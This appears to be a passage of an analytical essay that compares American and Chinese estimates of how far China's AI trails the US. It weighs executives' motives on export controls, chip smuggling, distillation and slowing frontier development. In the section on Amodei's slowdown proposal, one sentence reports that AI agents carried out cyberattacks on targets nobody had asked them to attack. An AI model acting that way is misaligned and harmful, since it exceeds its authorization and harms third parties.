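On the podcast, Gerstner raised the objection that "Jensen just wants to sell more chips". Huang answered that wanting America's economy to grow "doesn't make me wrong". He is right that a motive doesn't make a claim false, but the objection was about wanting to sell chips, and he replied as though it were about wanting American growth. He and his critics disagree about whether the two amount to the same thing.

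### The case for keeping developers on American chips

Huang's main argument for selling to China concerns programmers, particularly CUDA, the software they use to run calculations on Nvidia's chips. The argument would work about as well if China were six months behind as if it were three years behind.

Nvidia and others have spent many years building tools on top of CUDA for fields from robotics to drug discovery. Programs that rely on those tools need reworking before they can run on another company's chips. Each new tool makes Nvidia's chips more useful, which attracts more programmers, who write more tools. Huang described the depth of this ecosystem as part of CUDA's real "moat", or protection against competitors, in a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (transcribed by The Transcript Desk in *Jensen Huang*).

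According to Huang, half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese. He says that if they can't buy Nvidia's chips, they will write their software for Huawei's, and Huawei will get the same self-reinforcing growth that Nvidia had. He told Hamre that Chinese companies would then build all of their own technology, from chips to applications, and export it as fast as they could. American companies would lose more than their sales in China, because other countries would also be building on Chinese technology.

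Huang's example was 5G, the mobile phone standard. He said people thought policy had isolated Huawei inside China, but it had given the company a billion phone users to itself. Huawei grew to a huge scale by serving them, he said, and then sold its equipment to countries in the Belt and Road programme, through which China finances infrastructure abroad. Huang expects China to do the same with AI. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that he was still making this case a year later, saying that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market.

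He also argued that foreign sales pay for the research that keeps American companies ahead, and that a richer country can afford a stronger military. On the podcast he mocked an earlier slogan for export controls, "small yard, tall fence", saying the fence had ended up around America.

At CSIS, Huang said that the United States should first keep sensitive technology from its adversaries, then make sure that American companies get the best chips before anyone else, and only after that spread American technology as widely as possible. Most supporters of export controls could accept this order of priorities, but they would disagree with Huang about which chips count as sensitive, which his list doesn't specify.

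The strongest reply to Huang is that a chip sold today can start training a Chinese model within weeks, whereas the benefit of keeping Chinese programmers on CUDA would take years to appear and might never come. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposes selling China either powerful chips or the equipment for making them, according to EconoTimes. To weigh the two effects, we would need to know how much a given number of chips speeds up Chinese AI and how much Chinese software would stay on CUDA as a result, neither of which Huang quantified at CSIS.

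His plan also needs the cooperation of the Chinese government, which can push its companies towards Huawei whatever the US allows. Huang said on the podcast that China was entitled to give its own companies as much support as it liked, and he hoped that Chinese leaders meant what they said about an open market. If they didn't, the US could sell the chips, strengthen Chinese AI and still lose the programmers.

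The argument is also in some tension with what he told Chinese television. If China's AI will keep advancing without Nvidia, controls can't stop it. But then Chinese companies don't need American chips very badly, and a supplier has little influence over customers who can do without it. Huang could answer that Chinese companies would still prefer Nvidia's chips, and that America should exploit this preference. That is plausible, but a preference would give America much less influence than dependence would.

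### The Senate hearing of December 2026

Huang kept making the case in 2026, but Congress became more interested in where his chips were going. He declined to testify at a public Senate hearing on AI on June 11. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO's Private Dinner with Republican Senators* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that he had still found time for a private dinner with Republican senators.

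Jensen Huang finally appeared before the committee on December 3, in a hearing that lasted three hours, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

*Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), his written testimony, gives no estimate of China's lag. It calls Nvidia the world leader in advanced computing and promises to help "keep America in the lead", but doesn't say how long that lead is or what it is in. It restates his policy as three principles: the world should build its AI on American technology, America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country, and open models matter to America's freedom to innovate. *Jensen Huang's five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia's next steps* (Ahmed, 2026), from the day before, also linked Nvidia's plans to open-weight models and to keeping CUDA relevant.

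Huang's second principle leaves open how many more chips America should have than China. Ten times as many would satisfy it, and so would 1% more, but someone who wants the largest possible lead in compute would accept only the first.

Huang's comments on smuggling changed the most. At CSIS exactly a year earlier, he had made light of reports that people were smuggling his GPUs, saying, "I really would love to see it." He said each one weighed two tons and a smuggler would need enough of them to fill a football field. Now he told the committee's chairman, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

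He explained this partly by saying that Nvidia sells chips to other companies, which assemble the computers, and that the supply chain is very complicated. In his written statement, he said he believes Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer "it believed was diverting" them to China. That wording covers what Nvidia believed at the time of the sale, not where the chips ended up.

Several senators no longer trusted Huang. Warren accused him in her opening statement of "repeatedly" having "lied to the American people" to justify his sales to China, according to the transcript Hendrix published. Mollman and Feldman reported that the Republican Pete Ricketts also questioned his credibility. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) noted that he had once been certain that nobody was diverting his chips to China and that the country wasn't using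 American chips to train its weapons. Two days before the Senate hearing, he mostly answered "I do not recall" or "I don't know" during nearly 12 hours of questioning by House members.

Huang's change of position on smuggling is a reason to be careful with his confident statements, because he should know more about the movement of his own products than about the progress of Chinese laboratories. But he had more to lose by admitting to smuggling than by misjudging a rival's model, so the two kinds of statement may not be equally unreliable. His admission is only slight evidence of candor, since the press had already reported much of what he conceded.

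The smuggling matters more for Huang's argument about export controls. He had told the CSIS audience that people expected China's AI industry to fall back without American companies, and that this "absolutely has not happened". But if smugglers were bringing in computers with Nvidia chips, Chinese developers still had access to American technology. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

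China's progress is therefore a poor test of what Chinese companies can do when they are really cut off. Supporters of controls can say that the American lead would be longer if the government had enforced its rules, and Huang can say that the smuggling shows how hard it is to enforce them. The weight of either point depends on how many chips got past the controls.

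## What leaders of American AI companies say

Chinese progress had already cast doubt on export controls in January 2025. DeepSeek had just released two models, V3 and R1, that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost, and Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. Anthropic's Dario Amodei responded with an essay defending the controls, in which he estimated how far behind DeepSeek was and, unusually for an executive, gave enough detail for readers to see how he reached the estimate.

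### Amodei's seven to ten months

Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's V3 was "close to the performance of US models 7-10 months older". He was mainly comparing it with his own company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had trained Sonnet nine to twelve months before the essay, and DeepSeek had trained V3 in November and December 2024, which puts the two roughly seven to eleven months apart. The release lag was about six months, from Sonnet in June 2024 to V3 in late December. Amodei used training dates for both models, but outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for when it trained Sonnet.

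Amodei thought V3 was still well behind Sonnet on some tasks, such as real-world programming, so Sonnet's lead on those tasks was still growing. His other numbers allow a rough guess at how long that lead might have lasted. He supposed that V3 was behind the American models by a factor of about two in effective training resources, which he considered generous to DeepSeek, and he guessed that efficiency across the industry was improving about fourfold a year. At that rate, doubling efficiency takes six months, so on the same budget DeepSeek would have matched Sonnet around the middle of 2025, more than a year after Anthropic trained it.

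R1 was much closer to its American counterpart. DeepSeek made it by giving V3 a second stage of training, which taught it to reason through problems in steps. Amodei thought its results were similar to those of o1, a model that OpenAI had previewed about four months earlier. He said this kind of training was new, and companies had spent so little on it that a small increase in spending still brought large gains. Several companies could match one another for a while, but he expected that to end quickly as spending rose. So in the same month, DeepSeek was about four months behind on one type of model and up to ten months behind on another.

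Much of the public alarm was about cost. DeepSeek had reported spending about $6 million to train V3, while Sonnet had cost Anthropic "a few $10M's". Amodei replied that costs were already falling about fourfold a year and that V3 was weaker by a factor of two, so he would have expected it to cost about eight times less than American models from a year before. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 cost only five times less. A later developer pays less for the same capability whether or not it is gaining on the leader, so a low training cost is poor evidence that a lead has shrunk.

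Amodei argued that DeepSeek's success despite export controls on China showed little about what the controls could do later, when the best models would need millions of chips. He cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, and guessed that the major American developers had no more than two or three times as many, so he thought DeepSeek had not been very short of chips. He thought companies would most likely build AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" in 2026 or 2027. If China couldn't get millions of chips by then, he said, only America and its allies would have such models. Because AI can help to build better AI, he thought a temporary lead might become a lasting one.

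Export controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Amodei denied that they were a way to avoid competition, and he called many of the claims about DeepSeek's threat to American leadership "greatly overstated". An executive who only wanted protection would have had reason to exaggerate that threat, so his statement is slight evidence that he was sincere, though it was probably also what Anthropic's investors wanted to hear.

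### A narrow lead as a case for lighter rules

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, cited the same Chinese models as a warning in its March 2025 proposals to the White House for a national AI plan. "DeepSeek shows that our lead is not wide and is narrowing," wrote Lehane (2025), its vice president for global affairs. He did not say how many months of lead remained. He rated R1 no more highly than Amodei had, judging it "at best on par with several US models" and noteworthy mainly as a gauge of the competition.

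OpenAI based several requests on this. It wanted the federal government to shield AI companies from state laws, and counted 781 AI bills before state legislatures that year. It wanted American models to remain able to learn from copyrighted material. It also asked for more infrastructure and for government agencies to adopt AI faster, which would bring work to companies like OpenAI. On exports, it proposed keeping the AI Diffusion Rule's three groups of countries but moving more countries into the most trusted group, and it wanted allied countries to ban Huawei's chips.

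Lehane connected several of these requests to China. He argued that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones, and that Chinese developers are unlikely to respect copyright whatever America decides. Both points are plausible, but neither depends on whether the lead is three months or three years. OpenAI would also have benefited from most of the requests even if China had no AI industry.

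Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before the Senate Commerce Committee on May 8, 2025, at a hearing on how America could win the AI race. When the chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how close China was, Altman said it was hard to tell how far ahead America was, but "not a huge amount of time", according to Fortune (2025). He also called American models, including OpenAI's and Google's, the best in the world. Fox Business' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman* used the stronger phrase "barely ahead" in its headline. Altman's answer was vague enough to cover both three months and a year, so later events could hardly have proved it wrong.

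The answer suited what the witnesses wanted. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Transcript* that Altman and executives from Microsoft, the chip maker AMD and the data centre company CoreWeave all urged senators to take a hands-off approach to AI. At his previous Senate appearance, in 2023, Altman had instead proposed a licensing agency for powerful AI systems. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, the blogger thezvi accused him of a "pivot to jingoism" and of opposing all meaningful regulation. A strong new competitor might be a good reason to change his mind, but a company that has to follow the rules has an obvious interest in arguing that they will let China win.

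Altman's admission may have worried OpenAI's investors, but it helped the company with the senators who were deciding how to regulate it.

### Hassabis's "matter of months"

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, told a CNBC podcast that Chinese models were closer to Western ones than people had thought a year or two before. "Maybe they're only a matter of months behind at this point," he said, according to *Google DeepMind CEO claims China trails Western AI by only months* (Gülen, 2026). He cited the work of Alibaba and two other Chinese developers, the start-ups Moonshot AI and Zhipu.

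TechCentral.ie's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported that Hassabis thought the gap would close in a matter of months. This treats his remark, an estimate of the current gap, as a forecast of when it would close, but Chinese models could stay a few months behind for years.

Hassabis also doubted that Chinese companies had shown they could make scientific breakthroughs of their own. He attributed this to "mindset" more than to talent or hardware, according to TechCentral.ie. If he is right, China might keep catching up without overtaking, and chips are not the main obstacle to a Chinese breakthrough. This partly conflicts with Amodei's view that access to chips will largely decide who leads, though both could be right if breakthroughs depend on culture and exploiting them depends on chips.

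Hassabis heads a research laboratory, so the belief that original research is what counts flatters him and may help him hire researchers. His estimate of the lag is less convenient for him, because Google sells models that compete with the ones he was praising. He also gave the estimate on a podcast, not to legislators who were deciding on a rule. It deserves some extra weight for these reasons, but "months" is too vague to distinguish it from Amodei's figure or Altman's.

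### The distillation dispute

Anthropic's estimate has barely changed since DeepSeek's breakthrough. In July 2026 Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security policy, told the Aspen Security Forum that America was six to nine months ahead, which he called "kind of an average if you look at models", Seth reported. He may have used a different method from Amodei, and he was certainly comparing different models. In January 2025 Amodei had expected the gap in computing power between American and Chinese companies to "grow greatly" because of export controls, but if it did, the gap in models did not grow with it.

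Chhabra said America could have been "a year to 18 months ahead" without distillation. He accused nearly all of China's leading developers of training on the outputs of models from Anthropic and other American companies, and said Anthropic was closing millions of accounts a week that were involved in it. The US government has made a similar accusation of "industrial-scale distillation", according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

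If we match the low ends of Chhabra's two ranges and then the high ends, distillation halved America's lead, cutting it by six to nine months. If the ranges are independent, the reduction could be anywhere from three to twelve months. Either way, the longer lead is hypothetical. Anthropic can count suspicious accounts, but it can't tell from the count how much weaker the Chinese models would be without them. To work that out, we would need to know how much of each model's ability came from the outputs of American models and what its developer would have done otherwise. Some of these companies might have spent more on other training data and lost very little time.

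People who complain about distillation often conflate two claims. The first is that distillation makes followers *look* closer than they are, because a copied model may do well on familiar tests but badly on unfamiliar work. Better tests should reveal this. The second, which Chhabra made, is that distillation actually brings followers closer. If so, the lead really is short, because a country that reaches a level of capability by copying still has that capability.

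How a follower caught up still helps predict what happens next. A company can't train on the outputs of a model it can't yet use, so one that relied entirely on distillation would always be some distance behind and find it hard to overtake. Its lag would also depend partly on how long American companies wait to release their best models. A company that caught up through its own research isn't limited in this way.

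Amodei's essay of January 2025 complicates Anthropic's case. He took no position on reports that DeepSeek had distilled Western models, accepted DeepSeek's account of how it trained V3, and credited the model to "genuine and impressive innovations" in engineering. Eighteen months later, Anthropic relied on distillation to explain a lag of six to nine months, though Amodei had explained a lag of seven to ten months without relying on it. The two accounts are compatible if distillation has become much more common, or if Chinese companies would otherwise have fallen further behind for lack of chips. But a skeptic could say that the lag is about the same as it was.

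Chinese replies have mostly questioned the accusers' motives. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. He was responding to Amodei's wider proposals on China, but his point also applies to the distillation accusations, because if Washington accepts that China's progress is partly stolen, it has a reason to restrict products that undercut Anthropic's. Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, said in September 2026 that China firmly opposed attempts to distort the facts and smear it over AI. Neither reply addresses whether Chinese companies were distilling American models or how many months they gained by doing so.

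American developers have difficulty objecting to distillation on principle, because OpenAI asked the government to protect its freedom to learn from other people's copyrighted work. The cases differ, though, since someone who distills a model may be using its outputs to build a direct competitor. The legal argument is also separate from the length of the lead.

A successful crackdown on distillation would partly test Chhabra's claim. If Chhabra is right, the gap should grow from between six and nine months towards a year or more as Chinese companies lose access. In November 2026 Ahmed listed such a crackdown and export controls among the pressures on Chinese developers. The Commerce Department restricted those developers' access to rented chips in the same month, so if the gap grows, Anthropic will be able to credit the crackdown, and supporters of export controls the new rule.

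### Slowing down with a rival close behind

On September 12, 2026, Amodei (2026) made the size of the lead part of a different argument when he called on AI companies, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that a group of AI agents had recently carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, if developers used it well, could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong".

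Many people answered that China was too close. President Trump opposed a slowdown the next day, saying that America was ahead and that whoever won AI would win. Leavy (2026) sided with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The argument depends on three premises, and a short American lead supports only the first: that China is close enough to overtake, that it would keep going at full speed, and that a Chinese lead would be worse than the accidents a slower pace might prevent.

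Amodei accepts much of this argument. In the same essay, he warned that China could gain a geopolitical advantage if America sharply limited its own AI, trusting China to do the same, and China didn't. He wanted any agreement to include strict verification, and he thought democracies should slow down only as far as they could without losing their lead over China, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* ("Why Does Every Debate About AI's Brakes Have to Drag In China?", 2026). In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) again rejected a complete pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

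A country that is ahead can use some of its lead for testing and safety research and still be ahead afterwards. If America and China are improving their models at the same speed and only America slows down, each month by which it delays a given level of capability shortens its lead by a month. This is true whether the delay comes from a short pause or from a slightly slower pace over several years.

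By Anthropic's own figures, America's lead is too short to provide the extra year or two that Amodei wanted. Chhabra had put the lead at six to nine months, so if America delayed for a year and China carried on, China would end up three to six months ahead. Chhabra thought the lead could have been 12 to 18 months without distillation. In that case, a year's delay would leave America level with China or up to six months ahead. A two-year delay would put America behind in either case.

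Amodei's plan is meant to avoid this by slowing China as well. Stan reported that Amodei asked Washington to end sales of powerful chips and chip-making equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. He also wanted negotiations with China, provided export controls stayed in place. The plan therefore depends much more on whether these measures work than on whether today's lead is six months or nine.

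Anthropic's complaint about distillation lends some support to slowing down. If half of Chinese companies' progress comes from American models, slower progress in America would slow them too, and a month's delay would shorten America's lead by less than a month. Amodei made a related point in November when he wrote that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The people most convinced that China is copying should therefore worry less than others about how much of the lead a slowdown would give up. They could still object that China already has American models to learn from and might switch to other methods.

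Beijing saw the combination of cooperation and chip controls as a way to keep China behind. Its commerce ministry called Amodei's essay proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said that Amodei admitted he would eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. The plan is coherent from Washington's side, since the controls are supposed to provide the time that the slowdown uses up. It is less clear why China would agree to it. Salib expects China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so he thinks America will need a credible threat to bring about a mutual deal (*How to Make an AI Deal With China*, 2026).

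In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that America can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrated it. Bauschard asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. One could reply that sufficiently advanced AI would outweigh all of those, but Bauschard then asks why we should assume that America would still control something so powerful, given that Amodei himself fears losing control of it.

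The disagreement is over the third premise, so better measurements of the lead won't settle it. Someone who thinks that a three-month Chinese lead would be a catastrophe and that an uncontrolled AI is unlikely will want to keep every month of the American lead, while someone with the opposite view will want to use it all up.

Altman's record also suggests that the size of the lead isn't decisive. In May 2025, when he thought America wasn't far ahead, he wanted the government to hold back. In September 2026 he joined Hassabis and Elon Musk in supporting some form of slowdown or oversight, although China was hardly further behind. The testing company Artificial Analysis had ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3 third in the world in July, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

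### Anthropic's lead at home

A slowdown would also affect competition among American companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei proposed slowing down. The company had beaten OpenAI "at its own game", reported two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to go public. If every company slowed by the same amount, the leader would stay ahead. Karpf therefore objected to letting the industry police itself, even if Amodei's concern was genuine.

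*How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, concluded that the executives' real motive was "maintaining market dominance", and pointed out that their companies were still racing to acquire computing power and release new models. The newspaper has interests of its own, but it was reasonable to raise the mismatch between the companies' words and actions. David Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, made a similar complaint. He said that if OpenAI and Anthropic believed their models were dangerous, they could slow down by themselves, and that giving up some performance for reliability would be good business anyway.

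On November 30, Anthropic put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the next one, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Amodei wanted a law that would make all frontier developers wait 60 to 90 days.

The six-week delay is better evidence of sincerity than anything executives say about China, because Anthropic loses the time whether or not anyone believes the company. Six weeks is between a sixth and a quarter of the lead over China that Chhabra described. America as a whole would lose less than that if OpenAI or Google kept going and took the lead, so the delay mostly hurts Anthropic's position at home. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had given up "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission at several points, but he didn't say how many months it lost.

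Even this delay wasn't entirely against Anthropic's interest. Parekh noted that the company's shares, by then publicly traded, rose about 8% that morning. However, one morning's trading is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. A reputation for caution also helps Anthropic hire. According to Amodei, many recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down.

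Giving up six weeks is still a substantial sacrifice in this market. ABC News reported that by mid-September, about two months after Kimi K3 ranked third, new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had pushed it down to ninth.

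## What Chinese executives and researchers say

DeepSeek's founder apparently told investors at a private meeting that his company was 12 to 18 months behind, according to minutes that leaked in July 2026. At the time of the leak, Anthropic was putting America's lead at six to nine months. He was talking only about DeepSeek, and Anthropic about Chinese models in general, but it's still odd for a company to rate itself lower than an American competitor does. Chinese executives have made several modest claims like this, along with some confident ones.

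### From two years to three months

In April 2024, Alibaba chairman Joe Tsai said that China was "probably two years behind" the top large language models (Digital Commerce 360, 2024). He partly blamed American limits on chip exports. He said the limits had "definitely affected" Alibaba and other Chinese technology companies, but he expected China to learn to make advanced chips in the long run (Le, *Chinese firms lag behind US peers in AI development ‘by two years’*).

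Tsai was speaking on a podcast hosted by the head of Norway's government investment fund. The fund owned almost 2% of Alibaba, a stake worth about $3.5 billion, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Alibaba co-founder and Chair* (2024). Executives don't usually volunteer to a large shareholder that they are two years behind. Blaming export rules made the admission easier, because nobody could hold Alibaba's managers responsible for those rules.

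DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that people often describe Chinese AI as one or two years behind America's, "但真实的gap是原创和模仿之差" ("but the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation"). He said China would always be a follower unless this changed. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) published the Chinese text, in which he used the English word "gap".

A lag in months doesn't measure what Liang was describing, because a company that copies every advance within three months may never be first to anything. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made much the same criticism of Chinese companies in 2026, and it made his own laboratory look better. Liang, by contrast, was criticizing his own country's industry. He also had no investors to impress, since his hedge fund, High-Flyer, provided all of DeepSeek's funding and DeepSeek had no plans to raise money, according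 to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. But the remark suited a company that wanted to attract researchers by working on basic technology instead of products.

The estimates fell sharply after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. That March, Kai-Fu Lee, who runs the start-up 01.AI and used to head Google China, told Reuters that the gap had shrunk to three months in some areas, down from six to nine months. He thought China was already ahead in infrastructure software engineering, according to Free Malaysia Today's *DeepSeek narrows China-US AI gap to 3 months, says 01.AI founder* (2025). Lee's figure is plausible for reasoning models, since DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI previewed its o1 model.

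Tsai and Lee were probably measuring different things. Taken literally, Tsai's two years put China in April 2024 at America's level of April 2022, and Lee's three months put it in March 2025 at America's level of December 2024. China would have covered 32 months of American progress in 11 months. Lee's figure, however, applied only to areas where China was strong. Tsai's would put Chinese models in 2024 at a level from before ChatGPT's release, which probably overstates the lag, and he may have meant that China needed two more years to catch up.

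Lee also invests in Chinese technology companies, so he gains when people think well of them. Yet in the same month he predicted that DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance would end up dominating the Chinese market, leaving out his own start-up, 01.AI, according to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Sees Handful of Models Surviving US, China Shakeout* (2025). Praising competitors does less harm to a company that builds on their work. In 2026 Lee said that 01.AI would use Moonshot's Kimi K3 in its products and was preparing to sell shares to the public in 2027, according to the profile of him published with the recorded talk *How the Rise of AI in China Can Benefit the World* (2025).

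### Twenty per cent

On January 10, 2026, several of China's leading developers met in Beijing at AGI-Next, a conference that Zhipu and Tsinghua University organized. A Chinese technology blogger posted a transcript, and ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* translated about half of it.

Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, warned the audience not to take too much comfort from China's success with open models. He said some people might think that Chinese models had overtaken American ones, but "our gap might still be widening", because most American models are closed.

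His reason supports a weaker conclusion, because outsiders can usually test a closed model by paying to use it. If Tang meant that Chinese companies led a ranking that excluded America's best models, he was right that the ranking was misleading, but adding the closed models would correct it without showing that the gap was growing. If he meant that American companies were withholding better models, the gap could have been widening without outsiders seeing it, but he couldn't have known by how much.

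Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, was more upbeat. According to ChinaTalk's summary of his talk, he said Moonshot's K2 model had beaten OpenAI on important tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Both men could be right, since Tang was talking about the whole industry and Yang's claim covers only one model's results on particular tests.

Later the moderator of a panel asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Yao Shunyu, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to the Chinese internet company Tencent, thought the probability was "quite high". He said Chinese companies quickly reproduce what others discover and often improve on it, as they had with electric cars. He was confident they could master a proven method "within a few months or some period of time". He was less sure that China could make its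 own advanced chip-making machines, or that enough of its researchers would risk working on unproven ideas, a concern similar to Liang's complaint about imitation.

Lin Junyang (also known as Justin Lin), then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, called it "a dangerous question" and said that speakers at such events aren't supposed to pour cold water on everything. But he said that America might have 10 to 100 times as much compute as China, and that its companies were putting a great deal of theirs into research on the next generation of models. Alibaba, he said, used most of its compute to meet existing commitments. When the moderator pressed him for a number, he said 20%, which he considered "already very optimistic".

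The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports this as "less than 20 percent", a small difference that makes Lin sound gloomier than in the translated transcript.

Lin's 20% is a forecast about who will be in front, and it can't be converted into a lag. He and Yao might well have agreed on how many months behind Chinese models were that day. The forecast will also be hard to judge right or wrong. If a Chinese company is leading in 2030, that will be only weak evidence against the forecast, because Lin gave that outcome a one-in-five chance.

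### DeepSeek's two accounts of its lag

DeepSeek published its V4 models in late April 2026. In the accompanying technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company put itself "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the frontier.

DeepSeek gave that figure for performance on standard reasoning tests by the larger V4 model at its maximum effort setting, which makes the model reason for much longer before answering. In that mode, V4 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro but fell slightly short of their successors, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The estimate seems to come from placing V4 between these two generations. The older models came out about six months before V4, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. That gap fits the top of DeepSeek's range.

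In the same summary DeepSeek described its other results without converting them into months. V4 trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro on general knowledge but beat it on academic tests that involve very long documents. On agent tasks, in which a model carries out many steps by itself, V4 was slightly worse than the best closed models. Trilogy AI's *The Gap Closes Again* collected some of the scores that DeepSeek reported:

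| Test | Subject | V4 | Best American score listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 93.5 | 91.7 |
| HMMT, February 2026 | Competition mathematics | 95.2 | 97.7 |
| IMOAnswerBench | Olympiad mathematics | 89.8 | 91.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 87.5 | 91.0 |
| Terminal Bench 2.0 | Long tasks on a computer | 67.9 | 75.1 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | Recall of facts | 57.9 | 75.6 |

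DeepSeek could have published only the first row and claimed the lead, so it deserves some credit for including the last two. But it gave a figure in months, three to six, only for reasoning, one of its better subjects, and readers soon forgot the restriction. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* presented the figure as an admission about the whole model and added that the gap "feels further". An American government analysis put the gap at about eight months, according to Thorbecke's *DeepSeek Is Running Three AI Races at Once* (2026).

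DeepSeek was also criticized for comparing V4 with old rivals. Handy AI's *Model Drop* pointed out that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were already available by then, and that V4 was behind both on every test they shared. This is a fair criticism of the comparison. The newer models don't change how long V4 took to match its older rivals, but they do mean it was further behind the frontier.

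Liang's leaked figure came from a meeting with investors in May, about a month after V4 came out. Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that, according to the minutes, DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and had about a twentieth of their computing power. The company hoped to narrow the lag to three to six months, the range it had given in April as its current lag.

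The two accounts are compatible if Liang was thinking of more than reasoning tests, and he did talk a good deal about model size. He said the largest models had roughly 800 billion active parameters (the ones a model uses at each step), while China's best had tens of billions. The larger V4 model has 49 billion. He told the investors that DeepSeek couldn't afford to train a model with 800 billion even if it spent all its new money on compute. He spoke for four hours, according to the newsletter The Low Down, so his range is better taken as a rough impression than as a measurement.

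Liang blamed compute for all of it, including differences in talent. But according to The Low Down's translation of a circulated transcript, he also told investors that Chinese companies were behind in post-training, the later stage of a model's training, mainly because they had too little high-quality labelled data. He said they had been working on that for only about half a year and needed time, not more money or chips. So even by his own account, compute doesn't explain everything. The imitation he complained about in 2024 may still be part of the answer, though the two explanations overlap, since researchers with few chips can't try many original ideas.

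DeepSeek hasn't confirmed that the minutes or the transcript are genuine, and Bloomberg couldn't verify them. Bloomberg's sources said that DeepSeek had suspended its next round of fundraising partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*). That suggests he had said something similar, although reports based on a fake transcript might have frustrated him just as much.

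### What modesty costs

DeepSeek paused the fundraising itself and had no trouble finding money afterwards, so the pause doesn't prove that Liang's candor cost the company money. Before the leak, it wanted at least 10 billion yuan at a pre-money valuation of at least 480 billion yuan (about $71 billion). In October, when the claim that it was 12 to 18 months behind was already public, it raised $15.9 billion at a valuation of $90 billion, according to Sacra. Even if the $90 billion includes the new money, investors valued the rest of the company at about $74 billion.

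That makes Liang's figure a weak example of a statement against interest. It was also part of a good pitch to investors. If DeepSeek could get within 18 months of the leaders on a twentieth of their compute, and compute was all it lacked, then investors' money would directly address the shortage, because Liang was about to spend it on chips.

Tang had more to lose than Lin by telling the public that his American competitors might be pulling away. He had just led Zhipu to a listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange, according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, and new shareholders would rather hear the opposite. Lin had no newly listed company to protect, but by his own account he was spoiling the mood of the event. Apart from the credit they would get if proved right, neither man had any obvious commercial benefit from sounding pessimistic, so both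 were probably sincere, though neither could see what American companies had in training.

These executives and researchers had something to gain from the Chinese government. Tang suggested that the state could help give talented people more time for real innovation, and the moderator closed the panel by calling for more capital and compute. Researchers who want public support have to say that something is lacking. Liang of DeepSeek told investors that "the government won't give me a single cent", but a state-backed AI fund was among them. He may have been telling the truth, since an investment isn't a gift, but he still had a reason to make the chip shortage sound serious.

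Confidence is more effective at attracting customers and recruits, and it can help to sell shares. Liang expressed some at the same meeting, saying that Chinese companies might have a lasting advantage in cost and products. Fan and Li reported that DeepSeek was preparing for its own listing and could file as early as 2026, so it will need to persuade a much wider public that it can keep up.

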